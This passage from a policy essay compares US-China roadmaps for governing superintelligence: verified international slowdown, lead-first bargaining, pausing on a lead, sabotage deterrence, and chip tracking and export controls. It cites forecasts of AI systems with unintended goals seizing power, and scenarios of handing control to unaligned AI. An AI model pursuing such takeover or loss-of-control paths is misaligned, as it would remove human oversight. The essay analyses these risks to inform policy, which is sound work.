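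Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other won't.

Some algebra shows how much trust this takes. For one country, let *R* be the value of both holding back, *W* of racing while the rival holds back, *P* of both racing, and *S* of holding back while the rival races. The last three steps of the argument make *R* larger than *W*, because even an unopposed racer may face an attack, lose control or lose its democracy. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back too when

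*p* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *W*) + (*P* − *S*)].

If being left behind is much worse than a mutual race, *P* − *S* is large and the country needs to be almost certain that its rival will also hold back. Verification can provide some of that certainty, and it can make *S* less bad by exposing cheating while there is still time to respond. The argument therefore supports an agreement with strong inspections, but not one country stopping alone.

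This argument works well against anyone who wants superintelligence first because having it first would settle the contest for good. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race avoids a serious risk of war only if the rival doesn't grasp what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or still thinks it can win. The third condition requires a close race, which people who want a large lead are trying to avoid.

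Most of them would deny the first premise. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months but rejects the idea that either side can win for good. The US government wants a broad technological advantage. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue such an advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves gradually and militaries adopt it slowly, China has less reason to attack and the United States has more time to notice a loss of control. But Anthropic also expects an advantage in compute to compound, and the more confident someone is of that, the closer they come to accepting the premise they need to deny.

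A lead-builder could also doubt the third step, because an attack on American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government facing permanent subjection might take that risk. They show that such an attack could be rational, but not that it is likely.

The last part of their case is less convincing today. They thought inspection would be practical because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. In 2026 companies sell their most capable models to the public, and an ordinary commercial training run could be a step towards superintelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects more broadly that arms control based on counting and capping weapons doesn't suit AI, because AI is an all-purpose technology. MIRI and the AI Futures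 Project partly avoid this objection by counting chips, which are physical and expensive. They still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips, so both plans need inspectors inside the data centres.

### The odds that Plan A happens and lasts

Hamamoto reports figures from a supplement to the scenario, in which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project compared Plan A with its alternatives. The first column of numbers gives the range of estimates from five of the scenario's six authors. The other two give Lifland's median estimates, assuming governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029. "Takeover" means that AI systems with goals nobody intended seize power.

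| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company slows down by itself | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

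The 42% is the chance of a great future if somebody tries Plan A, not the chance that the plan succeeds. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

Other estimates are somewhat higher, though still low, partly because the question is looser. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance. Lawfare notes that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

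A deal would then have to hold from 2029 to 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3 to 15% chance that governments make the deal at all, that leaves roughly a 2 to 8% chance that they make it and it is still largely intact a decade later.

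Plan A can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to happen. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the chance of takeover by almost half a percentage point. But Plan C+ offers about two-fifths of Plan A's improvement over racing, and the US could begin it without China's consent.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, serious domestic regulation follows the international deal, but in August the group said that in reality it might be better to regulate at home first and expand from there. Hamamoto lists the group's four tentative options: temporarily pause improvements to frontier models; make companies reserve perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect; let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier; or have independent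 assessors enforce a maximum level of risk. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading labs spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race considerably. The group expects that slowing American labs would also slow China, because it would have less to copy.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

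American critics think an agreement would give China too much. Friedman argues that Plan A grants Beijing concessions that Washington will not make. The National Institute for Public Policy says China knows it is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone else down while it speeds up is to "its net advantage". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that Chinese leaders know American courts would make American companies obey a treaty.

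This objection is strong against an exchange of promises but weaker against MIRI's agreement or Plan A, which both assume that each side will try to cheat and rely on inspectors to catch it. But accepting inspectors is also a large concession. In the AI Futures Project's story of Plan C, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Plan A avoids this failure by assuming a wiser president. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario has America make only good decisions, while every other country has to behave believably. The low odds given to Plan A already reflect these assumptions.

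Other critics think Beijing would be the one to refuse. Mowshowitz reports the view that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Plan A treats the two countries equally by holding both under the same ceiling, but it gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20%, and everyone else the remaining 45%. Those shares weaken the complaint that Plan A gives China too much, but they also make it harder to see why China would sign. Mowshowitz concedes that if China insists on equality and the United States on superiority, there is probably no deal both would accept.

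He answers that the gains from a deal would be enormous and that crises change what governments will accept. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted the lockdowns and cash payments that governments soon introduced in response to Covid. That is a fair reason not to call anything impossible, but it doesn't show that an AI crisis would bring two rivals together, since it could just as easily convince each of them to race harder.

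Part of the expected gain depends on a very optimistic economic forecast. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and Astral Codex Ten argues that the surplus could satisfy everyone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario has growth like that. Mowshowitz thinks the recommendation holds even if growth is much slower. The safety argument still holds in that case, but there would be less wealth to persuade hesitant governments to join.

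Friedman also attacks the plan to put data centres in Canada and Mongolia, which he says treats those countries as convenient locations rather than as sovereign states. He thinks it could also make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, so neither side has to hurry. But if data centres are within easy reach of an enemy's army, a false alarm would force their owner to use or destroy them before losing them. Friedman prefers smaller steps, such as advance notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and crisis hotlines.

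Some people object to the controls themselves. Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls them a recipe for authoritarianism and says they violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections of speech and privacy. Scher and colleagues reply to the same worry that, without an agreement, control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. That reply persuades only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, is unsure whether to expect it and suggests that both camps agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown later. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to such an agreement, because people working on AI have already crossed many lines that once looked obvious.

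### Who decides when to raise the ceiling

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that the plan covers monitoring in detail but doesn't specify how the parties would make decisions. Inspectors can report how many chips a site holds and whether those chips are training a model. But even if both governments signed, they might disagree in good faith about whether a new model is safe enough to justify a higher ceiling, and inspectors couldn't settle that question.

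Plan A offers a partial answer. The governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and because nearly all research is public, they would argue over the same evidence. Kokotajlo doesn't want a single global regulator, because it would concentrate power in the way the plan is supposed to prevent, but without one each government in effect has a veto.

MIRI's Executive Council would have the same problem, since it starts with two members who distrust each other. A deadlock would do less damage there, because the training ban stays in place until both agree to lift it. Under Plan A, a deadlock would leave the ceiling where it is, so a government that preferred a long halt could get one by withholding consent, while one that wanted to move faster would have a growing reason to leave.

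## The case for gaining a lead first and negotiating afterwards

Some people want the United States to pull ahead first and then use its lead either to offer China a deal or to slow down and work on safety. Others would prefer that neither country win, and would have each hold the other back by threatening to disable any attempt at dominance. These plans rest on quite different assumptions about what China will do in the meantime.

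### Aschenbrenner's offer to China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the lead-first plan in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its allies need a healthy lead of perhaps two years, and that they should offer China and other adversaries a deal only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win".

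The United States would promise not to interfere in those countries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. *The Project*, a later chapter, gives more detailed terms for a wider group of countries, including non-democracies. These countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to safety measures for the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could be military as well as civilian. The United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them. Aschenbrenner takes the idea from the nuclear order, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

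He thinks a treaty before that point is "fanciful". Any government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other already was. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building some more gained little. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild would have had an enormous advantage. Limits on AI would resemble disarmament to zero if a lead of months is decisive.

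This is a good argument against a treaty without inspectors, but a weaker one against a treaty that accounts for nearly all chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government that cheated could reach dominance only very slowly with the few chips that stayed hidden. But a government could also openly leave the treaty and use its declared chips, and inspectors couldn't stop it.

In the meantime, Aschenbrenner expected China to race as hard as it could. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so he thought it might build the largest data centres faster. He expected American labs to have better algorithms, an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but thought Chinese spies could easily steal them. The most urgent step in his plan was therefore security hardening, which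 means protecting AI labs and model weights from theft. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.) He warned that without it the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Chinese models are still behind, so theft has not erased the American lead, but the lead is well short of two years.

Aschenbrenner thinks China would accept the offer because it would have no better choice. He compares China's position to Iraq's in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive, even against nuclear weapons. He assumes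 that armies would field the results quickly. Ding's work on the slow spread of general-purpose technologies gives some reason to doubt this.

If Aschenbrenner is wrong about this, China can refuse the offer. If he is right, the offer will be hard to time. He says in a footnote that there is a limited window before one country pulls away for good, and that its rivals will have a big incentive to disable its computing clusters during that window. He intends the deal partly to prevent such attacks, so the offer must reach Beijing after Chinese leaders accept that they have lost but before they decide to strike, and they may do both at once.

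The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Please don't win the AI race* swaps the roles to make this easier for Americans to see. In its scenario, China is about to build superintelligence and refuses to discuss how to govern it. Members of Congress realise that the United States might win a war today but would certainly lose one later. Catching up no longer seems possible, and even cutting China's lead to a few months would hardly help. Few American politicians would wait calmly for Beijing's terms in that position. The example gives a reason to doubt plans that rely on China waiting patiently, though it doesn't show that China would attack.

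China would also have to trust the American promise. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a couple of years would let the United States destroy China's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, without heavy losses. Once the United States had that lead, nothing but its own restraint would stop it from breaking its promise of non-interference. He doesn't explain how Washington could bind itself, and a Chinese leader who doubted the promise might prefer to risk a war.

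One remedy is to offer reassurance much earlier. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends that Washington signal to Beijing that it doesn't mean to destabilise the Chinese leadership's authority. The two countries would still compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they sold nuclear power technology to developing countries, but they would also cooperate on shared dangers. Brakel (2024) went further in *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, arguing that cooperation serves American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. Brakel was then director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, and was worried by the influence of Aschenbrenner's essays, which Ivanka Trump had just shared online.

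Early reassurance is easy to offer in words but harder to combine with the rest of Aschenbrenner's plan, because a government openly trying to gain the power to disarm China can't easily persuade China that it has nothing to fear.

### Burning the lead

A lead can also provide time for safety without any deal. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The United States might delay further progress by six months, or give a large fraction of its compute to alignment research. He thinks it would almost certainly do neither with a lead of only two months.

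Marsh's Plan B, or "burn the lead", is a whole plan based on this idea. Once the US government has its lead of at least a year, it uses the most capable AI it can still control for alignment research. The plan doesn't require China to agree to anything. China keeps racing in the meantime, and the United States sabotages Chinese projects to slow them down.

The name "Plan B" now refers to a different plan. According to SmarterX, *AI 2040* uses it for fighting China with an American-led coalition, and calls burning the lead Plan C. In this version of burning the lead, the United States pauses for a few months and leaves Chinese projects alone. China keeps working at full speed during the pause, so the lead runs out sooner.

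How long could such a pause last? Suppose American officials believe they are *L* months ahead, measured at the pace Chinese labs have kept up so far, but could be wrong by *e* months. Suppose also that AI has sped up Chinese research to *c* times that pace. The United States can then stop for

(*L* − *e*) / *c*

months and be confident that China won't overtake it. If officials estimate the lead at 12 months, could be wrong by four, and face Chinese labs working at twice their old pace, they can safely stop for only four months. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner mentions would need an estimated lead of 16 months. If Chinese spies steal the best American model, *L* falls to nearly zero overnight. Burning the lead therefore depends on security hardening as much as Aschenbrenner's offer to China does.

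Officials also need a good estimate of the lead, and today's estimates vary a great deal with the test, even though Chinese companies publish many of their models. A secret government project would be much harder to judge. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay before the next training run because alignment tests have given ambiguous results. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead with them. He offers no rule for making the decision, and says only that it needs a serious chain of command. Doubt about the size of the lead would probably favour carrying on, because officials who stop for too long may visibly lose the race, while the danger of stopping too briefly is still hypothetical when they have to choose.

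Even if they knew the lead exactly, they would still have to choose to use it up by slowing down. A company that stops alone may lose its place to another American company, which is one reason both Marsh and Aschenbrenner want the government involved. But a government that has spent years and enormous sums getting ahead may not want to stop either. The AI Futures Project doubts that the winner of the race will have much of a lead, and it doesn't expect the winner to slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk.

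In *Winning arms races* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what people who want to win would do with a year's lead. They might hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, seek a worldwide ban backed by air strikes, or share the technology with Beijing to placate it. They might also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China's systems arrived. Even if someone has a good plan for that year, the people in charge by then may not follow it, because an easier stopgap will usually be available.

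A lead could still be useful despite this objection. Anthropic's recent delays, though they last only weeks, show that a leading company will sometimes wait when it could go faster. But a roadmap that relies on a much longer pause should specify in advance who will order it and what evidence will trigger it. Neither Marsh's outline nor Aschenbrenner's essays specify this.

A pause also has to end somehow. Marsh sees four ways out of a government-backed race, none of them comfortable:

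- The United States uses AI that it controls to gain overwhelming power, and imposes its will on China and everyone else.
- It hands control to superhuman AI systems earlier, before it knows that they are aligned, because this may be a quicker way to win.
- China realises that one of these is coming and escalates, perhaps to a world war.
- The two countries make a deal after all.

People who favour negotiating later are counting on the last of these outcomes. Marsh expects it to be harder to achieve than a deal now, because inspectors would have more chips to find, the stakes would be higher, and each side would have worse information about the other. A government-backed race would also concentrate power at home, since leaders could claim that strategy required them to keep the best models to themselves and that openness would slow the country down.

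The AI Futures Project's story of the later Plan C is no more encouraging. By 2030 the US government can see that AI is about to automate AI research completely, and it presses the leading company to pause for safety work. The companies resist, and so does China. The project considers this better than an unrestrained race but still a bad plan, partly because it thinks the risk of a world war is too high. A few months are also probably too little time for alignment, and even if alignment succeeds, somebody has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. Still, Lifland estimates that plans of this type have a clearly better chance of avoiding an AI takeover than a race does. Someone who thinks an international agreement is out of reach could reasonably settle for one.

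### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A rival facing defeat may attack, which is a problem for the other two plans, but they argue that this danger can keep the peace. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. A government that expects this has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

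Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject an American monopoly on superintelligence because trying to get one would provoke the attack. Katzke and Futerman had used the same threat a few months earlier to argue for cooperation. Under MAIM, cooperation isn't necessary at first. China and the United States each go on developing AI, watch the other's projects and keep the means to disrupt them.

Many of the strategy's measures would nevertheless suit a government that wanted to win. Besides deterrence, the strategy has two parts. The first is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, controlling their export and protecting model weights from theft. The second is to compete by using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces and by making more chips at home. Anthropic and Feith want many of the same measures, but mainly to hold China back. If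 an official tightened the licensing of chip exports, Beijing would have trouble telling which plan the official was following.

The two roadmaps conflict over the defence of data centres. Aschenbrenner wants the American project to protect its data centres against sabotage and outright attack. MAIM works only while both sides' projects remain easy to disable. If one country made its data centres safe, the other would lose its means of deterrence and might act before the defences were finished.

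Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear of a sudden bid for superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks such a bid is too easy to make for any agreement to survive. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it is so easy to stop that nobody will make it. The dispute turns largely on *m*, the chance that a rival notices the bid and disables the project in time. Let *W* be what a state would gain from a successful bid, and *D* what it would lose if its rival stopped it, including the cost of any war that followed. The threat deters that state when

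*m* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure, *m* has to be above 90%. The more decisive people expect superintelligence to be, the larger *W* becomes and the more reliable the threat has to be. Threatening greater damage would raise *D*, but it would also make retaliation more likely, which would give the threatening state more reason not to follow through.

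Noticing a bid for dominance in time may be the hardest part, because companies are automating AI research gradually. Claude took on a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, and no single month was obviously the start of a bid. If deterrence is already working, it hasn't stopped this automation. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly answer that an ordinary company selling its models to the public isn't making an aggressive bid, but the same company could become part of one without building anything that looks different from outside.

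Another criticism, from Marsh, is that sabotage buys much less time than a deal would and could plausibly lead to a third world war. Marsh is also wary of improving America's ability to sabotage Chinese data centres, because that might make racing more attractive to the United States and increase fear on both sides.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project nonetheless included a similar threat, called "mutually assured compute destruction", in its own plan for an international agreement. Mowshowitz calls it a version of MAIM. The data centres in Canada and Mongolia are the plan's safeguard against a government leaving the agreement and racing with its declared chips.

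However, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat before there is any agreement, when each government has to judge the other's projects mostly through its spies. In *AI 2040* the agreement comes first, and inspectors can tell both governments what the data centres are doing. The governments are then more likely to notice a real violation and less likely to mistake an innocent training run for one. Friedman's warning that a false alarm could push a government into using or destroying its data centres applies to both versions, but the danger is greater without inspectors to correct the mistake.

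## Which early steps clash and which do not

Protecting data centres is one of about ten steps that governments will have to decide on in the next few years. The two kinds of roadmap conflict on many of these steps, though not always in the same way. There are four kinds of conflict:

- A contradiction: a government can take either step, but not both.
- Competition: it can take both, but they need the same money, people or political effort.
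- A mixed signal: it can take both, but one gives a rival reason to disbelieve the other.
- A lasting obstacle: one step changes the world so that the other becomes harder later.

The table sorts the ten steps this way. The steps towards a lead come mostly from Anthropic's *2028* and the White House's AI Action Plan. The steps towards an agreement come mostly from MIRI's draft, Marsh and *AI 2040*. One entry is a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work. It comes from *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president in which the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, recommended "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

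Few of the steps have firm dates. White House officials expected to carry out the Action Plan within six to twelve months of July 2025, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, so that period has passed. Marsh, writing in 2025, was looking two or three years ahead. MIRI's draft lists measures governments could start at once, followed by five undated stages.

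| Step | Towards a lead | Towards an agreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | End sales and remote rental to China; decide in 2026 | Supply only monitored sites, including Chinese ones, once a deal starts (2029 in *AI 2040*) | Lasting obstacle if controls push chips out of sight |
| Chipmaking equipment | Tighten controls on machines and servicing; decide in 2026 | Keep chipmaking in a few countries from now on; inspect factories under a deal | Some overlap, since fewer factories are easier to watch |
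| Chip tracking | Location checks to keep chips out of China, by July 2026 | A register that both sides can check, starting now | Same name, different systems |
| Lab security | Protection against the most capable states, as soon as possible | Protection against terrorists and rogue states, starting now | Compatible until it keeps inspectors out |
| Secrecy of research | Keep new methods from Chinese labs, starting now | Under a deal, publish nearly all research (*AI 2040*) or ban the dangerous part (MIRI) | Contradiction |
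| Government AGI project | A Manhattan-style programme now, in some plans; others rely on companies | None now; perhaps a globally monitored project after a long halt | Mixed signal |
| Data-centre building | Faster permits, by July 2026 | No secret sites, starting now; new sites ready for inspection before a deal | Lasting obstacle unless builders plan for inspectors |
| Government expertise | More staff to enforce chip controls, from 2026 | Expert advisers by about 2028; thousands of inspectors in time for a deal | Competition |
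| Crisis channels | Safety talks, preferably from a large lead; no date | Hotlines now, then secure lines between senior officials | Compatible |
| Domestic limits on training | Fewer regulations, by July 2026 | Notice of large training runs first, a cap later; no dates | Contradiction once the cap applies |

In the row on chipmaking equipment, the roadmaps overlap more than their rivalry would suggest. Scher and colleagues want governments to keep advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries and coordinate their controls before there is any agreement. The controls are meant to keep chips, equipment and know-how away from "groups of concern", but having fewer chipmaking countries would also give inspectors fewer factories to watch. Beijing would still see the controls as an attempt to hold China back.

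### Contradiction: a cap on training

American companies can't train the largest models they are able to and also obey MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about five times that much. A government would have to choose between imposing the limit and letting the companies carry on, because more planning or money wouldn't make the two compatible.

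But the contradiction would not arise at once. In the first of MIRI's stages, the United States and China make joint declarations and start tracking chips. In the second, they warn each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms. A company could comply with all of this and still train as fast as it liked. The two governments negotiate the cap only in the third stage and bring it into force in the fourth.

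Some people would put off the choice by making the cap conditional. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 recommendations that combine steps towards a lead with preparations for an agreement. It wants the government to decide in advance how much risk from automated AI research is too much. Companies could continue at full speed unless the risk exceeded that threshold, in which case the government would encourage them to move staff and compute to safety research or to putting existing AI to use.

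Scher and colleagues argue that waiting risks spotting the danger too late and would also make the eventual agreement more intrusive. Inspectors only have to prevent certain training runs if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, but once one exists, they also have to control who runs it and for what. They would need the same control over a model that can do much of AI research, since its discoveries could make up for a limit on hardware. Companies are already automating some of that research, so a government that waits may lose the chance to make the simpler agreement.

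### Competition: the same few experts

Both kinds of roadmap call for more people in government who understand AI. They may still conflict on this step, though it looks like the easiest one to agree on, because there are few such people and the jobs planned for them differ.

At least seven of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI would help companies stop Chinese labs from copying their models and help write security guidelines for model weights, both of which serve an American lead. It would also jointly lead a consortium to develop the verification technology an agreement would need, and run prize competitions for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would have to close gaps in those controls and keep a register of chips.

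A shortage of specialists is a bigger problem than a shortage of money. The institute asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI and says an ideal set of chips for testing verification devices might cost tens of millions, which are small sums compared with what AI companies spend. But its optimistic count is that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Marsh calls talent a major early bottleneck for the executive branch, because the government pays much less than companies do and senior officials may give specialists little freedom.

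Congress also has limited time. Supporters of chip controls want it to pass several bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Marsh wants it to create a joint committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, that could summon the heads of AI labs and hear classified evidence. Congress could do both, but Marsh notes that it moves slowly and that few members know the subject well. Supporters of the chip bills probably need the same members who would lead the committee.

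A government can reduce this kind of conflict by hiring and training people. Marsh suggests a reserve corps of AI specialists and secondments from universities and nonprofits, which could keep paying most of the seconded staff's salaries. Training people takes time, though, and Marsh expects that a deal allowing companies to run models but not train them would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

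### Mixed signals: a programme to win and a promise of restraint

The Special Competitive Studies Project set American "domination" as the goal of its moonshot memo. Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission that had called for a Manhattan-style programme, similarly said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

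Washington could start such a programme and still set up a hotline to Beijing. It could even sign the joint declaration in MIRI's first stage, under which both countries would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. But Chinese officials would probably treat a large programme to get ahead as better evidence of American intentions than the declaration, because the programme costs far more.

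From abroad, an American AGI project designed for safety might not look very different from one that wasn't. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven features that would reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of AGI development. Chinese officials could see the budget and the construction sites, but they would have little evidence of safeguards inside a secret project. Marsh thinks the project could still reduce racing among American companies, though it could also concentrate power and might be run badly.

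Whether a signal seems mixed depends partly on its timing and presentation. If Washington announced the programme together with an offer of inspections, Beijing might interpret it differently than if the offer came two years later. A government can also cancel a programme, although suspicion may remain.

### Lasting obstacles: data centres that nobody planned to inspect

According to MeriTalk, the Action Plan's main proposal for data centres is to ease permits so that companies can build them faster. More data centres would increase the American lead in compute. They would also be useful under Plan A, which needs a great deal of compute once training resumes. But inspectors may have to monitor these data centres later.

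Marsh wants the government to pay for an "inference-only" kit for data centres. Inference means running a finished model, and the kit would let a company keep running approved models but prevent it from training new ones. Without the kit, the only sure way to stop training might be to unplug the chips. AI companies would lobby hard against that, because running models for customers is their main source of revenue. Marsh suggests trying the kit on small American data centres first, then requiring new ones to be able to install it quickly. If companies build for several years without such a rule, the government will have to alter many more sites during a crisis.

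Every year of building also adds to the number of chips that inspectors could miss. Suppose they can trace 98.5% of chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates. Let *N* be the number of chips in the world today and *g* the factor by which that number grows each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the figure Scher and colleagues use, then after *t* years the missing chips can do as much as

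0.015 × *N* × (3*g*)ᵗ

chips can do today. If the stock of chips doubles each year, a one-year delay multiplies what the missing chips can do by six. With the Institute for Progress's broader estimate of at least tenfold gains in efficiency, the multiple is 20 or more. The calculation assumes that inspectors always miss the same share. They might miss a smaller one, because giant data centres are hard to hide, or a larger one if governments start building secret sites. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run sites exist yet, but think that could change as governments see what is at stake.

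The order of steps matters most when one step creates a lasting obstacle to another. If officials start a register of chips before the building boom, they can list each chip as it leaves the factory. If they start it afterward, investigators have to look for chips that companies bought years earlier and may since have resold. Order matters less for the other kinds of conflict, because a government can later lift a cap on training, hire more experts or, with more difficulty, repair a bad impression.

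This doesn't always favour the steps towards an agreement. Washington can't take back chips once China has them, and nobody can unpublish an algorithm. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan objected to its call for open research partly for this reason, arguing that people who are unsure which policy is right should prefer plans they can amend later. By the same reasoning, either side should delay the steps that are hardest to undo, except for steps such as the register, where the delay itself causes the harm.

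### Two kinds of chip tracker

Supporters of both kinds of plan want to know where AI chips are, but for different purposes, and they would build different systems to find out.

The Action Plan gives the job to the Commerce Department, working with the White House and industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The aim is to use location features on advanced chips to make sure that none are in "countries of concern", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025). A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. Its reply time limits how far away it can be, and a secret key stored in the chip proves that the reply is genuine. American officials only need to know whether the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. They don't need to track chips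 in the United States or chips that China makes for itself, and they have no reason to share the results with Beijing.

Plan A requires a tracker that shows both governments where all the chips are, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. That includes the chips in every large American data centre. The governments would also need to know what the chips are doing, because a chip in a declared building could be training a forbidden model. In an example from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, each side might have to prove that certain chips are only running models, not training them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps on a data centre's network to record evidence of what the chips are doing, and computers with no outside connection to check random samples of the records.

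The two trackers could conflict in practice even if they shared some hardware. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust location reports from a device that an American company designed, especially if that company held the key. Under an agreement, owners could keep using the chips they declared, whereas under the American ban, anyone holding a banned chip has a strong reason to disable the tracker or fake its location. If Washington enforced a ban for several years and then offered the same device for mutual inspection, many of the chips that mattered most might already no longer be tracked.

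Some technology policy experts have warned that a compulsory tracker could also push trading partners towards foreign chips without the location feature, Export Compliance Daily reports. American officials would then know less about where the world's chips were, whichever roadmap they were following.

Some designs could reduce the conflict. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could start a register of chips by themselves, and the government could later check it against a Chinese one. Marsh would also let countries buy chips that carry verification devices, which would give buyers a reason to accept the devices. Both ideas work better if officials plan for mutual inspection from the start, because China could learn nothing from a list of chips found abroad about the far larger number in the United States.

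## Do chip export controls help or prevent Chinese participation in verification?

If the United States and China ever agree to monitor each other's AI chips, they will have to start by counting them. American export controls should make the count easier by reducing the number of chips in China. But they also encourage smuggling, push China to make its own chips, and give Chinese officials a reason to distrust tracking devices. The balance depends on the type of control, because a ban on selling chips gives buyers a reason to hide them, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines mainly limits how many chips there are to count.

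### What the controls cover

The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. CSIS describes the controls as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap with China. The other half is building more compute in the United States and partner countries.

Export controls on finished chips set limits on how fast a chip can calculate and exchange data with its memory. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed case by case applications to ship China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. It normally refuses applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

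Memory is a separate bottleneck. An AI chip is only useful if data reaches it quickly enough, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. According to Anthropic, China can't yet make this memory at scale. The Institute for Progress wants the government to enforce its export limits on the memory more strictly.

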